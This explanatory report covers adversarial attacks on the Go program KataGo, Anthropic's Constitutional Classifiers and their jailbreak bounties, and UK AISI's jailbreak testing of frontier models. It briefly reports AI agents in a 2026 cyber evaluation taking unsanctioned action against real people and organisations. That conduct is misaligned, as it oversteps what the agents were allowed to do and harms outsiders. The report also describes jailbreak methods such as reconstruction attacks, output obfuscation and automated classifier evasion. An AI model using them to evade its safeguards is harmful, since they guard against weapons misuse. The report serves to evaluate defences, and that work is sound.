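For the second defence, the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair themselves. In each round the victim trained until its results levelled off, playing 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. The researchers then froze the victim and trained the adversary to beat it.

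With 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though an amateur could have refuted its opponents' strategy.

Each new adversary also used a ring, but varied its size, its position on the board and especially the stones inside it. One surrounded a very large group. Others depended on ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing single stones, and the ninth used a small diamond of stones. The victim had to learn each variant separately, whereas a person who knows how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

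The ninth adversary won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Because the extra training had also made the victim about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play, that figure needs to be compared with the win rate of the original, undefended KataGo, which beat the victim 66 per cent of the time with equal search. But training the original KataGo had taken about three times as much computing as training the adversary.

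The ninth adversary had also grown up alongside the victim, round by round, and an outside attacker would not have had that advantage. So the researchers trained two more adversaries that met only the finished program:

- One started from the same early version as the gift adversary, yet it learned to build rings anyway. It leaves many of its stones one move from capture and then threatens to cut the ring. KataGo protects the connection when it should be capturing stones, and loses the whole ring. This adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
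- The other won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. It opens by passing several times. When it plays Black, this works only because a KataGo setting prevents the victim from passing in reply and winning on the spot, so the 91 per cent partly reflects how the researchers configured the test.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had suggested that the flaw might come from KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone has to pass through many layers. The network might learn a local rule for whether a group will survive, and that rule could fail for a ring that stretches across much of the board. The open-source programs known to share the weakness were all convolutional, and the closed ones probably were too.

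In a transformer, the design behind chatbots, every part of the input can draw directly on every other part within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a version designed for images, and trained it by self-play for 563 V100-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals, but before one of those wins the researchers asked the professional to avoid an opening the program handled badly.

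The original cyclic adversary, without further training, won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The attack needed a lot of computing. The further training alone used about 73 per cent as much as the transformer's own training, and the 467 per cent in the table also includes the computing used for the original adversary. However, the transformer's training had been short, and Pelrine found it the easiest to beat by hand of the programs he attacked in the study.

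The adversary also beat the 16-layer transformer on 13-by-13 boards. The program should have done better there if it lost on full boards because it had too few layers to follow a ring around them. The researchers then built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an 80 per cent chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original ring position correctly.

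### Which explanation fits

The transformer result counts against the idea that convolutions cause the blind spot. The same adversary also beat a convolutional program that the team had trained the same way for comparison, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness found only in transformers.

The type of network may still affect how bad the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. What they call the attack probability was 24 per cent for this network and 70 per cent for a purely convolutional one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against recorded attacks.

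A better explanation is that the training examples lacked variety. Nearly a fifth of the victim's games in the nine-round defence were against ring-building adversaries, compared with well under 1 per cent in KataGo's main training, yet the victim still lost to the next variant. An adversary tends to repeat whatever version of the trap works, so thousands of games can show the victim little more than that one version. Rings differ in size, in the liberties of the groups around them, in whether the stones inside can live, and in many other ways, and nine adversaries cover only a few of the combinations.

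The remaining possible cause is something more general in how these programs learn. Tseng and colleagues point to self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. Their experiments can't separate this from a weakness of deep learning as a whole, since all the programs they attacked learned by self-play. A hint comes from the networks that Ju and colleagues tested, which learned from a million human games instead. The convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so self-play may matter mainly because it produces so few of them. That wouldn't explain why a human can work out the general rule from a few rings when these networks can't.

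### Stopping a known attack and stopping the next one

Repairing KataGo against an attack that had already been found worked well and took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 V100-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as "quick and easy". But none of the defences stopped new attacks of the same family.

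Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. That follows if a program has to withstand every attack from the day of its release. A developer who can spot a new attack in use and retrain within days is better off, because each attack works only briefly. The researchers propose defences that update while an attacker is still learning, but they didn't test any.

### What a higher cost of attack is worth

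Some attacks needed more compute after the defences were added. The most successful adversary against the nine-round program took 7,337 V100-days, more than three times as much as the original adversary, and won only 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original had won 82 per cent against an unrepaired KataGo at a million visits. But at 256 visits, a new adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games after about 500 V100-days, less than the original had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired program. The protection therefore depends on giving the program plenty of time to search. Even then, search corrects ring mistakes inefficiently, because a victim needs more additional search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself.

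An attacker also needs to train an adversary only once, and others can then copy its strategy. After studying the adversary with the oblong ring, Pelrine beat the December 2023 network on his third attempt, when it was using 4,096 visits. The previous adversary's trap was harder to copy, taking him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he succeeded only after disguising the decisive threat as a natural move with another purpose. Forcing attackers into more intricate traps may therefore slow down people who copy them, even when it adds little to the computation an attacker needs. An attack trained against one defence can also work against another. The ninth adversary had never trained against KataGo's own repaired networks, yet it won 36 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

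The measured compute is also only an upper limit, because somebody may find a way to get the same result with less. Adversary training is hard to predict. The original adversary had improved abruptly after a long period of little progress. When one of the later adversaries stalled at 4 per cent, the researchers couldn't tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to improve in the same way.

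### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network released after the May 2024 one. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a much larger network, which it lists as the strongest with a reliable rating. The ratings don't measure resistance to adversarial attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, which don't use them.

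The program has also begun moving away from purely convolutional networks. KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, mention experimental support for training transformers, which the playing engine could not yet run. In a later, undated notice, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go-analysis company AI Sensei reports that KataGo has released transformer networks and that AI Sensei's servers now use the strongest of them. The notice describes fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention rings. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect a transformer to remove the weakness by itself, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper one would.

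### Adversarial training when the players share a goal

Go is a convenient setting for adversarial training because it is zero-sum, so an adversary that tries to make KataGo lose is trying to win. When two players share a reward, such as two robots preparing a meal together, an adversary can make its partner fail by refusing to help. The partner learns nothing from this because no way of playing would have worked.

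Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and give a small example. The victim chooses A or B, and the adversary chooses C, D or E. The adversary's choice of E gives the victim −1 whatever the victim does, so an adversary that only wants to hurt its partner always plays E. Lauffer and colleagues add a condition: the adversary may pursue its objective O only with policies that would be a best response to some partner. In symbols, it solves

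maximise O(π) subject to π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

where π is the adversary's policy, π′ is any policy a partner might follow, and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to it. E is never a best response, so the condition rules it out. D is allowed, because it is the right reply to a partner who plays B. If the victim always plays A, the adversary can therefore punish it with D, and the victim learns to play B more often. It ends up choosing A and B equally often, which earns it at least 0.5 on average against any rational partner.

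A learning program can't easily check this condition directly, so the researchers built it into the training. The adversary practises with a separate program, called a manipulator, and tries only to maximise its own reward in those games. The manipulator calculates how changes in its own play would alter the adversary's next learning steps, then adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that will harm the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator. They report that the method avoided self-sabotage and outperformed earlier methods in several cooperative games.

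The method would not have given KataGo a better defence than ordinary adversarial training. In a zero-sum game such as Go, the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to that victim, so the added condition changes nothing.

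## Constitutional Classifiers: paying outsiders to break a safeguard

KataGo's defenders could test each repair by training another adversary. But when Anthropic was developing Constitutional Classifiers, skilled people were still better at jailbreaking a language model than any automatic method, so the company paid outsiders to attack the new safeguard. It is a set of safety classifiers meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

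### Written rules, invented examples and two checks

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe which requests the classifiers should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and which they should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned these rules into training data. A language model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote requests covering every category, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and they added harmless requests so that the classifiers would learn what ordinary use looks like. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

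The first system had two classifiers, both language models retrained for the job. The input classifier read the user's prompt. The output classifier read Claude's answer as it appeared, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. The user kept whatever had already appeared, so the classifier had to recognise a harmful answer early.

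### The first bounty

Anthropic ran its first test of the system as a private bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their experience, available time and ethical judgment. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The participants knew how the system was built. They tried to make a Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers answer ten questions about weapons, and a single report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the model answered.

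The top prize was for a universal jailbreak, defined here as one approach that got detailed answers to all ten questions. Anthropic cares most about these because a person without expertise would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all of that person's reports. If each step of a ten-step project had an independent 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 per cent. Assuming independence makes the defence look stronger than it is, since someone who gets past the classifiers on one step has learned something useful for the next. An attacker could also find a missing step elsewhere.

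To grade participants' answers, the researchers first had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, then turned its answers into a checklist of key points for each question. A grading model counted how many of those points appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants learned which answers had passed and could usually resubmit once.

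None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none passed on more than five. One report first seemed to succeed completely, but the researchers traced its success to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the grader than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points through their length. An answer could therefore pass the checklist without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

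Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' effort from usage logs, calibrated against self-reported hours. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

But this prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product. Its resistance showed that classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks from this group of attackers, but not that they could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

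### The public demo and the one universal jailbreak

The researchers then built a version that was cheaper to run and refused far fewer requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same research, 86 per cent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks worked on Claude without classifiers and 4.4 per cent worked with them. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000. But this version covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that classifiers built by the same method refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic under the broader rules from the bounty.

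From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. The demo had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and 339 participants passed the first. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chat exchanges. The often-quoted 3,700 hours come from this demo, not the earlier bounty.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because its inventor had to feed in parts of the last answer and rework the method for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not count as universal under the contest's rules. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes and paid the four a total of $55,000.

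The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers after someone broke through. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

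The grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that grading again would have changed 0.26 per cent of all results, and it regraded submissions from the two people who had been stopped at the last level.

### What changed in January 2026

The two classifiers shared a weakness because each checked only one side of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited this. Reconstruction attacks scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking material. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that isn't given the question.

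Attacks like these also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 49 per cent under one attack and 32 per cent under another. Cunningham and colleagues saw the gap between the two attacks as a worrying sign that attackers could find other methods that reduce the model's performance less.

The researchers first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This used about 50 per cent more computing than the old pair. To reduce that, they arranged two classifiers in a cascade, in which a small one screens everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

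In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. It calculates a weighted sum of the activations, the internal numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing an answer. In the paper's worked example, which uses openly available models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe was awkward because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that sentence towards 50 per cent, though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting the error at each token t by

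w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so training does not penalise the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

In use, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the system based its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe and 45 per cent on the classifier. In tests on old jailbreak attempts, this average worked better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

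### Results for four versions

Anthropic kept paying outsiders to attack successive versions of its classifiers. In May 2025 it opened an invitation-only programme for unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. Experienced red-teamers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). By the final version, the maximum reward was $35,000 and participants received sample questions with their checklists. Rewards now favoured attacks that drew more detailed answers to more questions.

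All four campaigns in the table used eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give. The universal jailbreaks in the table got answers to all eight. The computing figures are relative to the last-generation system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
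|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the final version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. It counts as a universal jailbreak under the description in a footnote of the paper, which is an attack that works on "a majority of target queries", but not under the headline result, which includes only attacks that got answers to all eight queries.

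CNAS describes the January 2026 result as the first time Anthropic's defences withstood universal jailbreaks. The prototype also withstood them in the first bounty, but it refused nearly half of all traffic. The newer result is more impressive because the system was efficient enough to use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it required roughly 1 per cent extra computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

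The same announcement reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 per cent with the early 2025 system to 0.05 per cent with the final version. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, refusals fell by just under a third, and the two intermediate systems refused slightly fewer requests than the final one. The average also doesn't show that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Anthropic later deliberately set the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 to be cautious, accepting more false alarms.

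### What zero successes can show

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of producing a universal jailbreak, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 198,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.0015 per cent, or one in 66,000. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. For high-risk vulnerabilities, with one success in the same number of attempts, the bound is about 4.7/n, or 0.0024 per cent.

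This is a much tighter bound than an ordinary benchmark can give. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of test prompts and calculated that zero harmful answers on the largest, which has 2,100 prompts, would still allow a true rate of up to 0.14 per cent. But even one in 66,000 may not be rare enough, because attempts take little effort. If that were the true rate, anyone who made another 198,000 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

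The counts also do not establish that the final version resists attacks better than its predecessors. The last-generation system let through four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts made on the final version would find 1.14 on average, and none about 32 per cent of the time. They would find at most one high-risk vulnerability about 12 per cent of the time at the last generation's rate, and 48 per cent of the time at the cascade's. The final version may well be better, but it had the fewest attempts of the four, and the researchers had changed the rewards and half of the questions since the first two campaigns.

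### Attempts are neither independent nor typical

These calculations treat the attempts as independent. In practice, participants see what the classifiers block and change their next query, and many attempts are small variations on the same idea. If the 198,000 attempts amounted to only 1,000 distinct ideas, and variations on a bad idea always failed, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.3 per cent per idea, about 200 times higher than the bound per attempt.

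The questions also differ in difficulty. In the first bounty, four reports passed on the hardest question and more than 30 passed on the easiest. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cautions that the formula for repeated independent attempts does not necessarily describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. A single query can't be a universal jailbreak, because the attacker has to get eight answers.

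It may make more sense to count people or hours than attempts. None of the 183 active participants in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the upper bound on the share of similar people who would find one is about 1.6 per cent, or one in 61. For the final version, zero successes in 1,736 hours are compatible with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. The same evidence sounds much less reassuring in hours than in attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines how AI developers report such tests, makes the related point that a count can be interpreted only with the sampling rule, the target behaviour and the criterion for an error.

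Real attackers may also differ from the people in the test. Anthropic picked the first participants partly for their ethics, and they could collect their money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A criminal group or a government might want more detail and spend far more to get it. Many ordinary criminals would be less skilled than the participants and would have no grader to guide them.

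The cascade is a direct example of the problem. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 0.0005 per cent, a third of the bound for the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bound described the bounty's participants reasonably well but was little guide to what these experts could do.

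*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for them. The same question applies to the grading here, since a strict checklist can miss an answer that would help an expert and a loose one can pass a long answer that would help nobody.

### Failures that a jailbreak test doesn't measure

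A bounty tests the classifiers while they are running, but the software around them can also fail, and they can be switched off. The bug that let 128 extra tokens through was in the surrounding software. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Measuring attack success rates would not have revealed this gap, because nobody needed a jailbreak.

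An attacker who gets past the classifiers may still face other safeguards, because Anthropic also monitors conversations after the fact and restricts who can use some functions. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe an addition to that monitoring: Claude rates the safety of each conversation straight after responding. On Claude Fable 5, these ratings caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Since June 2026, the ratings have exposed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Anthropic can then investigate, but the user may already have the answer.

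### Why the attacker has to move second

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much adaptive attacks matter by retesting 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The defences included protective wording in the prompt, retraining on known attacks and separate classifiers.

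The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against fixed lists of older attacks or automatic methods not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, chose and adjusted their attacks for each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. They used three kinds of automatic attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants, and checked the successful automatic attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the grader.

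Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. On a subset of tasks, an automatic search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. KataGo's repairs had shown the same pattern.

The study is a limited guide to real risk because the researchers set out to test whether each defence could be broken at all, and did not try to measure how hard that was. A collective success rate of 100 per cent means only that at least one of several hundred people succeeded each time. A defence that stops all but the best of them could still be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

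The 12 defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, but Anthropic's bounties already met the study's main requirement, because participants attacked the actual system and changed their methods in response to it. In at least the first bounty, they also knew its design. Their failure is therefore far better evidence than if the system had only blocked a fixed list of attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested later Claude models with four families of automatic attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the attacks that succeeded adapted to the model's responses.

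The bounties lacked an automatic attacker that could adapt to the classifiers by itself over hundreds of thousands of queries. The UK AI Security Institute built one and reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

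## The UK AI Security Institute: government testers who find jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that attacks commercial AI models with their developers' consent. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 leading AI systems and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested.

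### What the companies agree to

The companies take part voluntarily, as AISI said of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2025. AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing.

Companies have released models without waiting for AISI to finish testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that AISI was still attacking the safeguards when the model came out in June 2026. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

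The testers often see more than a customer would. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they could read the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer, and the exact wording of the policy it applies. They also saw immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. For Fable 5, Anthropic shared the launch version of its safeguards against cyberattacks and let AISI choose its own methods. AISI used manual and automated jailbreaking, as well as probing by cybersecurity experts.

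AISI separately measures what a model can do with few or no safeguards, since this determines how much harm a jailbreak could cause. It tested early versions of Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Capability tests also carry risks. During one cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed how it secures its tests.

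The companies whose safeguards failed publish most of the AISI results that name a model. Anthropic published AISI's statement on Fable 5 verbatim, while OpenAI summarised the findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. AISI also publishes independently, but its trends report doesn't name the jailbroken models because it wasn't meant to compare developers. It is unclear from what AISI and the companies have published who has the final say over a finding's wording or timing.

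The companies get a list of flaws to repair. Anthropic credits AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding blind spots in Anthropic's filters that the company could then correct. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, it reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI, which reproduced them and changed the safeguards. AISI then attacked the model again.

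### How long a universal jailbreak takes

AISI often reports how long its experts needed to break a system. In the trends report, it compared two leading models released six months apart. The earlier one took 10 minutes to break and the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. In this comparison, an attack counted as successful once the model complied with a high proportion of harmful requests, whether or not its answers were accurate.

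| Model | Result published | Forbidden requests | Time needed | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed earlier model | December 2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known flaw |
| Unnamed later model | December 2025 | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including tasks with several steps |
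| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Cyberattacks | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours, over several rounds | Universal jailbreaks, some of which completed long tasks |

The fortyfold increase reflects a great deal of work on one kind of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's results, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies also differ widely, with some of the latest models at the time taking around 30 minutes to jailbreak and others around five hours.

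More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in classifiers and safety training.

The times in the table seem to stop rising in 2026, but the later tests covered requests for help with cyberattacks. Much of what an attacker might ask for is also routine work for network defenders, so developers can't block it as freely as they can block help with biological weapons. If 10 minutes was typical for cyber requests in 2025, the six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5 would be a large improvement. However, these were different models, and Davies did not give a separate figure for cyber.

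GPT-5.6 is the newest model for which AISI's times appear to be public. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI had also run an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. The best attack it found worked on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's experts still got past the safeguards, although they had the inside view described above. OpenAI says it has worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

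For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported a refusal rate instead. In its own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. That is a clear improvement against those attacks, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

### Why hours are a rough unit

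Davies calls the time needed "a pretty rough metric". His team had been attacking leading models for two years, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice who can copy a published attack doesn't have to develop one, and AISI's 10-minute result came from a flaw that was already public.

Research done before a test usually isn't counted in the test's time either. The automated attack that AISI announced in February 2026 took months to develop. Running it then cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's. The time and money needed for the jailbreak therefore depend on whether the attacker has to invent the method.

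Luck matters as well, because each figure usually comes from a single search. Suppose two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and the testers always have the same chance of finding a working attack in the next hour. The probability that the second model takes at least r times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + r)

By luck alone, the second model would take at least twice as long a third of the time, and at least 40 times as long only about 2 per cent of the time. So the fortyfold difference in the trends report probably wasn't luck, but the difference between six and seven hours could easily be.

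The figures also measure the time taken to reach different goals. Getting a model to answer one forbidden question is easier than getting it to carry out a long attack that uses software tools many times and gives a classifier many chances to intervene. A table of hours can therefore show a large change within the same kind of test, but it can't rank GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

No system AISI has tested withstood its attacks, but AISI still sees value in safeguards that experts can break in a day. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models and become cheaper to reproduce later. If the most advanced models are hard to misuse in the meantime, defenders can use the same abilities to prepare. Safeguards that take longer to break help preserve that head start.

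### What AISI found on Claude Fable 5

Published accounts of the Fable 5 test disagree. CNAS wrote that AISI developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it within days. In the newsletter article *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Uren (2026) reported that Anthropic said AISI had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.

Anthropic's system card supports CNAS. It includes a statement from AISI reporting that its testers took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task using tools. They could not reliably get it to complete long tasks, and they were still modifying the attack when the model was released.

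The 1,000 hours come from a public bug bounty that Anthropic ran with Gray Swan, a company that organises such contests. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June, they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks, but no universal one. A separate private contest on Fable 5 had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. But participants in these contests had no programmatic access to the models, so they couldn't run heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them.

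AISI's jailbreak was not universal by Anthropic's definition, which requires a jailbreak in this field to unblock most or all cyber tasks. AISI's statement doesn't use the word "universal". Anthropic's test tasks ranged from a few uses of a tool to extended work. The AISI attack covered several kinds of question but had not reliably worked on long tasks by the time of release. Anthropic had concentrated on protecting long tasks because it believes they are what makes widespread abuse possible.

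Anthropic also wrote that it expected the safeguards to hold for several days against top experts. AISI's testing didn't show whether they would, because the testers had made only partial progress after two or three days. AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long tasks. A separate report, from researchers at Amazon and other companies, preceded the temporary suspension of Fable 5 later that week.

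### The February 2026 disclosure

On 17 February 2026, UK AISI announced that an automated black-box method had produced universal jailbreaks against classifiers used by Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had shared the results with both companies before publishing, but did not say in the announcement how long they had to respond. Both companies developed measures against this method, and each confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind that had beaten its system.

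AISI withheld the code, the text of the attacks and some details of the algorithm. It was far more cautious than the KataGo researchers, who released nearly everything, but a working attack on these classifiers could help someone obtain dangerous biological information.

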